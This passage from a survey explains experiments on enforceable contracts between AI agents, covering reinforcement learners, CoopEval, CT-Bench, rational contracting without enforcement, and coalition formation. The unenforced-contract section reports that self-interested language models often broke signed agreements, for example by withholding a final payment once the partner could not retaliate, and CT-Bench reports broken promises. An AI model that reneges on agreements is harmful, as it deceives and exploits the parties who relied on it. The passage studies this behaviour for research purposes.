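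Better tools for commitment and disclosure may not reduce conflict at every stage, even if perfect tools would eliminate Fearon's two causes. Clifton points out that agents whose threats become more credible may commit to carrying out threats more often. If their targets do not give in often enough to offset this, the total harm from conflict could rise. Clifton therefore also recommends designing AI systems to reason cautiously about commitments and giving their overseers guidance on which kinds of commitment to discourage.

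## Experiments with enforceable contracts between AI agents

Researchers can make enforcement perfect in an experiment by writing it into the software that runs the game. If a contract sets a penalty of 2 points for defecting, the software deducts them from the defecting agent's score, and the agent cannot refuse. Such experiments can show whether agents propose good contracts, sign them and act sensibly under them, and sometimes how they divide the gains. Because the software guarantees enforcement, the experiments can't show whether AI agents could make contracts binding outside the laboratory.

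### Contracts between reinforcement learners

Early experiments used reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. In *Get It in Writing* (2022; journal version 2024), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let these agents sign contracts that transfer reward between them depending on their actions. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect unless another agent vetoes it.

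Christoffersen and colleagues' main theorem is that if the agents can write a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the highest joint total. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, which rules out empty threats. The proposer has to offer each other agent only what that agent would get without a contract, and it keeps the rest, so it gains most when the total is as large as possible. In the data dilemma, the proposer would get 3 and its partner 1. This division is at the edge of the core, whereas the Nash bargaining solution gives each agent 2.

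With three agents, the same procedure can lead outside the core. In the earlier example with 100 to share, C could propose a contract that gives it almost everything, because a veto would leave all three with nothing. A and B could earn 80 together, but the rules do not let them sign without C. The theorem also requires a single proposer. If several agents can make proposals, one may use its own contract to raise its payoff from rejecting the next contract, and the outcome can be inefficient.

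One of the test games, Cleanup, rewards agents for eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing. Selfish learners did badly, even when they could give one another reward as gifts. With a contract that paid for each piece of waste removed, two agents did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise their total reward. Groups of four and eight did worse under ordinary training, probably because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues largely overcame this by first training the agents under randomly chosen contracts, and only then teaching them to propose and accept contracts. However, the researchers designed the contracts, and the agents chose only the size of the payment.

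### Contracts compared with other mechanisms

Language models can write their own terms. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used them to compare contracts with three other ways of sustaining cooperation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They told every model to maximise its own points and matched the models in every possible combination. The models played four games:

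- The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the data dilemma.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, which drives the price down to 2.
- In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to entrust money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the investor invests and the partner shares, and 4 if neither does. If the partner keeps the returns on an investment, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.
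- In the Public Goods Game, each of three players decides whether to contribute 1 to a fund that pays 0.5 to every player for each contribution.

Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw a record of the new partner's recent play. A longer version of the record also covered the partner's earlier partners and those players' own earlier partners. Under mediation, players could let a mediator with a published plan choose for them. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

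The players had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player wrote a proposal, and then they all voted, approving as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. The players then decided whether to accept the winning contract (or use the winning mediator) and played the game.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can, in principle, support cooperation. If every player prefers an outcome to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs, provided that repeated interactions are likely enough to continue and that reputation includes the longer record. The proof generalises grim trigger, since players follow the better plan until someone deviates, then return to the original equilibrium. But general defection, with everyone rejecting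 the contract, remains an equilibrium too. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect one mechanism to work better than another.

In practice, they differed greatly. On the table's scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Average with all models equally common | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, longer record** | 0.23 | – |
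| **Reputation, shorter record** | 0.32 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, as non-cooperative theory predicts, and only GPT-4o often cooperated.

Contracts probably did best because a player doesn't have to guess what the others will do if a contract makes cooperation dominant. In the Public Goods Game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma 81% did. In both games, defecting gains a player the same amount whatever the others do, so the necessary penalty is easy to work out. Contracts for the Trust Game need more careful drafting, because the gain from defecting depends on which player defects and what the other does. An investor that expects the partner to keep the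 returns gains 4 by not investing, but the partner can gain 10 by keeping them. A single penalty, paid by any defector to the other player, therefore makes cooperation dominant for both only if it is above 10. Claude's contracts for this game supported cooperation 83% of the time, and the other models' contracts did so between 50% and 67% of the time.

The vote also helped, because a group needs only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and the players accepted the winning contract even more often. Mediation did worse mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often did not let the winning mediator choose for them.

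Reputation worked badly for a different reason. The models usually defected against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and more information about the past made the results worse.

For the last column of the table, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, as if users were switching to the most successful ones. Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models and payoffs fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the models that handled the mechanism poorly, and the remaining population cooperated almost completely. For example, GPT-4o's payoff under contracts was only 0.37 against the final population. The result suggests that selfish users would have no reason to abandon models that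 cooperate under these mechanisms. But the simulation included only six general-purpose models, and none had been trained to exploit the mechanisms.

The models did not share the gains from contracts equally. When all the models were equally common, Gemini without reasoning had an average payoff of 1.14 and Claude 0.56. A payoff above 1 comes at other players' expense, since no outcome of these games has a higher total than full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The averages combine four games, including one in which the players have different roles, so they cannot be compared with a particular bargaining solution. They do show that an agent that agrees to poor terms can do badly even when contracts are enforceable.

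The newest of these models date from late 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The newer models should be able to write such contracts easily, because each game has only a few actions and the software monitors all of them. It is less clear how well they would handle contracts that leave room for loopholes.

### Code and plain language

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that have to plan a route as well as make a deal. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, a red agent and a blue agent cross a four-by-four board, and an agent gives up one chip of a square's colour to enter it. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue chips, and each also has 2 green ones. An agent that reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and an agent that fails to reach it gets nothing.

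Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen 3 models on 80 boards. They told each model to be selfish and had it play against a copy of itself. On 20 boards, both agents can finish alone. On another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs help.

In the main version of the game, the agents can only promise to pay for each other's later moves, not swap chips directly. An agent that has already received help can therefore break its promise. Without contracts, the agents did not keep 32% of these promises when they fell due. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku to 94% for the smaller Qwen model.

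Before the first move, the agents could negotiate a contract that listed which squares each would pay for. Another language model, the larger Qwen, served as the judge, and its role depended on the type of contract:

- For a code contract, the judge turned the negotiated terms into a structured list, which both agents had to approve. From then on, software transferred a chip whenever an agent moved onto a listed square. If the agent that owed the chip had none left, its score dropped to zero.
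- For a plain-language contract, nobody condensed the terms. The judge reread the entire negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the proposed move. If it did, the software transferred the chip.

The table shows the agents' joint reward as a fraction of the maximum, and how often both agents finished when each needed the other.

| | Joint reward, all boards | Both finished, boards where each needs the other |
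|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0.77 | 61% |
| **Code contract** | 0.89 | 79% |
| **Plain-language contract** | 0.75 | 46% |

Plain-language contracts seem to have failed because their vagueness left agents believing they had already secured what they needed. A code contract lists exactly what it covers, which makes the gaps easier to see. When each agent needed the other, both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the two agents needed four chips between them, so they still had to make further deals during play. Agents with plain-language contracts made half as many of these deals as agents with code contracts. When they turned down a deal, they cited their contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for agents with code contracts. Careless judging did not cause the failure. Wyse and colleagues found only three mistakes among 1,155 moves that the judge approved,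 although this count does not include moves that it wrongly refused.

Code contracts helped most when one agent would otherwise have had to trust an unreliable partner. In additional games on boards where each agent needed the other, GPT-4.1 played against the smaller Qwen model. When GPT-4.1 moved first, its average score rose from 0 points without a contract to 54 with a code contract, and Qwen's rose from 8 to 47. Haiku kept all its promises to GPT-4.1, so that pair had less need for enforcement. When GPT-4.1 moved first, their combined score was 130 without a contract and 120 with a code contract.

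Contracts also helped less when the agents could swap chips on the spot. Their joint reward was 0.81 without a contract and 0.84 with a code contract. In a simultaneous swap, neither agent has to rely on a later promise, so there is little for a contract to enforce.

These averages come from small samples, since every model except GPT-4.1 played only once on each board with each type of contract. The models are also much weaker than today's strongest, which might notice the gaps in a plain-language agreement. The finding that code was better may therefore not last, but it shows that accurate enforcement isn't enough if the parties misjudge what they have agreed to.

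### Who gained on the unequal boards

When only Blue needed help, code contracts raised Blue's average reward by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. Both agents did better than they could have done alone in only 6% of these games. Bargaining theory predicts that Red would charge for its help. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models could not work out a profitable set of squares and a new route at the same time, and settled for balanced terms. In 49% of the code contracts on these boards, each agent agreed to pay for the same number of squares.

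A third type of contract is easier to compare with theory. An agent could promise the other up to 20 of its points if it finished, and software made the payment at the end. Suppose Red can finish alone in six moves, for 70 points, and Blue needs one red chip to finish. If Red provides the chip, Red ends with 65 points and Blue with 75. Blue would get nothing without Red's help, so the deal adds 70 points to the total. The Nash bargaining solution and the Shapley value both split this gain equally, which gives Red 105 points and Blue 35. Blue would have to pay 40 points to reach that split. With payments limited to 20, the Nash solution is for Blue to pay the full 20.

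In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red demanded 20 points for a single red chip, Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18. On the board just described, this would leave Red with 83 points and Blue with 57. Red would gain 13 points from the contract and Blue 57, even though they settled close to Red's demand. The agreement is close to the Nash solution under the rules, and much better for Blue than an equal split of the gain.

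Such hard bargains were not typical. Over all the unequal boards, GPT-4.1 playing as Red secured an average of 12.9 points more than it promised in return. When neither agent could see the other's position, chips or best route, the figure fell to 5.1. Red could no longer tell how badly Blue needed its help, so Blue benefited from private information, though such information can prevent deals altogether. Red also opened every negotiation, and it secured about 60% of the promised points even on boards where the agents were equally placed. Rubinstein's bargaining model gives the first proposer an advantage too, though a small one if the agents are patient.

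Points contracts barely raised the joint reward, from 0.77 to 0.78. They gave Red a reason to help Blue finish but did not enforce the promises to pay for particular squares, and the agents still broke 30% of them.

### When nobody enforces the contract

In both benchmarks, software carries out the contract, so neither shows what the agents would do if they could break it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tests agents without this enforcement. The agents were newer models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash) told to maximise their own payoffs. In the simulation, a customer and a caterer negotiate in plain language, then spend 11 weeks alternating between payments and deliveries. Ingredient prices can change, food can spoil, and either side can stop honouring the contract.

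To test whether the models would keep a contract, separately from how they negotiated one, the researchers gave them 180 ready-made contracts. One of the partners was a program that kept to the contract until the other side broke it. With this partner, the models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, and it typically withheld the final payment after the caterer had delivered everything. By then the caterer could not retaliate, just as players in a repeated game cannot punish a defection in a known final round. The models did not keep easier contracts more often.

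When the researchers told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models also earned less, because much of their advantage had come from breaking contracts. The experiment shows that capable models told to pursue their own payoff do not reliably treat a signed agreement as binding, so a habit of keeping promises cannot explain the cooperation in the enforced experiments. It doesn't measure how often these models would cheat under different instructions.

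Enforcing the contracts would not have solved every problem. An analysis of the models' reasoning classed about 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only about 56% of the suppliers'. Penalizing every failed delivery would therefore often have meant punishing a mistake. Many contracts were also poor. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts would have left at least one side worse off than no deal, even if both had kept to them. In one of the most unpredictable environments, only three of the nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides on average.

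Sajja and colleagues found that the models rarely added clauses for events such as a failed delivery unless the prompt encouraged it. Without such clauses, strict enforcement can hold an agent to a promise it no longer has the resources to keep. Cooperative game theory avoids this difficulty because it assumes the value of each coalition is known, whereas these agents had to estimate what a contract was worth before signing it.

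### Choosing whom to sign with

Two agents can either sign with each other or act alone, so two-player experiments cannot test most of coalition theory. The three-player game in *CoopEval* does not test it either, because the vote selects one proposal for the whole group and two players cannot make a separate deal. Guo and colleagues, whose agents chose groups without any contracts, note that research on language models in games has concentrated on two-player games. *Shapley-Coop* builds Shapley values into its bargaining procedure, so it cannot show that agents would arrive at those values by themselves.

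In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) came closer with a game called Harvest, in which four GPT-4 agents pick apples that grow back faster near other apples. Under a contract, an agent that picked an apple in a sparse area had to pay the others. When all four agents could use contracts, their total harvest rose by 33%. When only two could, it rose by 15%, and those two collected about 29% more than the others. The other two responded by picking more aggressively, which gradually reduced that lead.

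This differs from the earlier fraud list example, where the agent that stays outside earns more than the members. Yan and colleagues observed that contracts also kept agents out of one another's way, which gave members a benefit that outsiders did not share. But they ran each version only five times, and the researchers decided which agents could sign. When agents could choose their contract partners and the contract's length, performance got worse. GPT-4 agents also sometimes agreed to leave certain apples alone, picked them anyway and paid the penalty. Current models would probably handle these choices better.

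In the clearest test of binding coalitions, *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) gave each of five reinforcement learners a weight and offered a fixed reward to the first team whose weights added up to at least 15. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepted, the deal was final and the agents left out got nothing. If anyone refused, there was some chance that the game would end with no reward. Otherwise, a new round began. The agents trained on 500,000 games and then played with sets of weights they had not seen before.

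A game with five agents, weighted 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, illustrates what cooperative theory predicts. Any three agents can form a winning team, and so can four of the pairs: 6 and 9, 7 and 8, 7 and 9, and 8 and 9.

| Agent's weight | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of total weight** | 14.3% | 17.1% | 20.0% | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| **Shapley value** | 6.7% | 15.0% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 31.7% |

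The agents with weights of 7 and 8 have the same Shapley value because they can complete the same kinds of team. The agent with a weight of 5 needs at least two partners to win, so its value is much lower than its weight suggests. The core is empty because any four of the five agents can win without the fifth.

Bachrach and colleagues found that the agents' average rewards corresponded closely to their Shapley values. This also held in a second version of the game, where agents formed teams by moving to the same patch of a grid and stating how much they wanted. The learners did better than bots that followed fixed formulas. When all five agents were learners, each got about 20% of the reward on average. A bot in the same position got 17.8% if it bargained for shares in proportion to weight, and 18.5% if it used Shapley values.

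In these games, the Shapley value predicted what an agent could expect on average over many games, before it knew whether it would be included in a coalition. It did not describe individual agreements, because every agreement excluded somebody. The first deal a team accepted was binding, which settled who was in the coalition and prevented endless switching even when the core was empty. Nobody has yet repeated the test with language models that can negotiate their own terms, or let an excluded agent try to buy a place in a team that has already signed.
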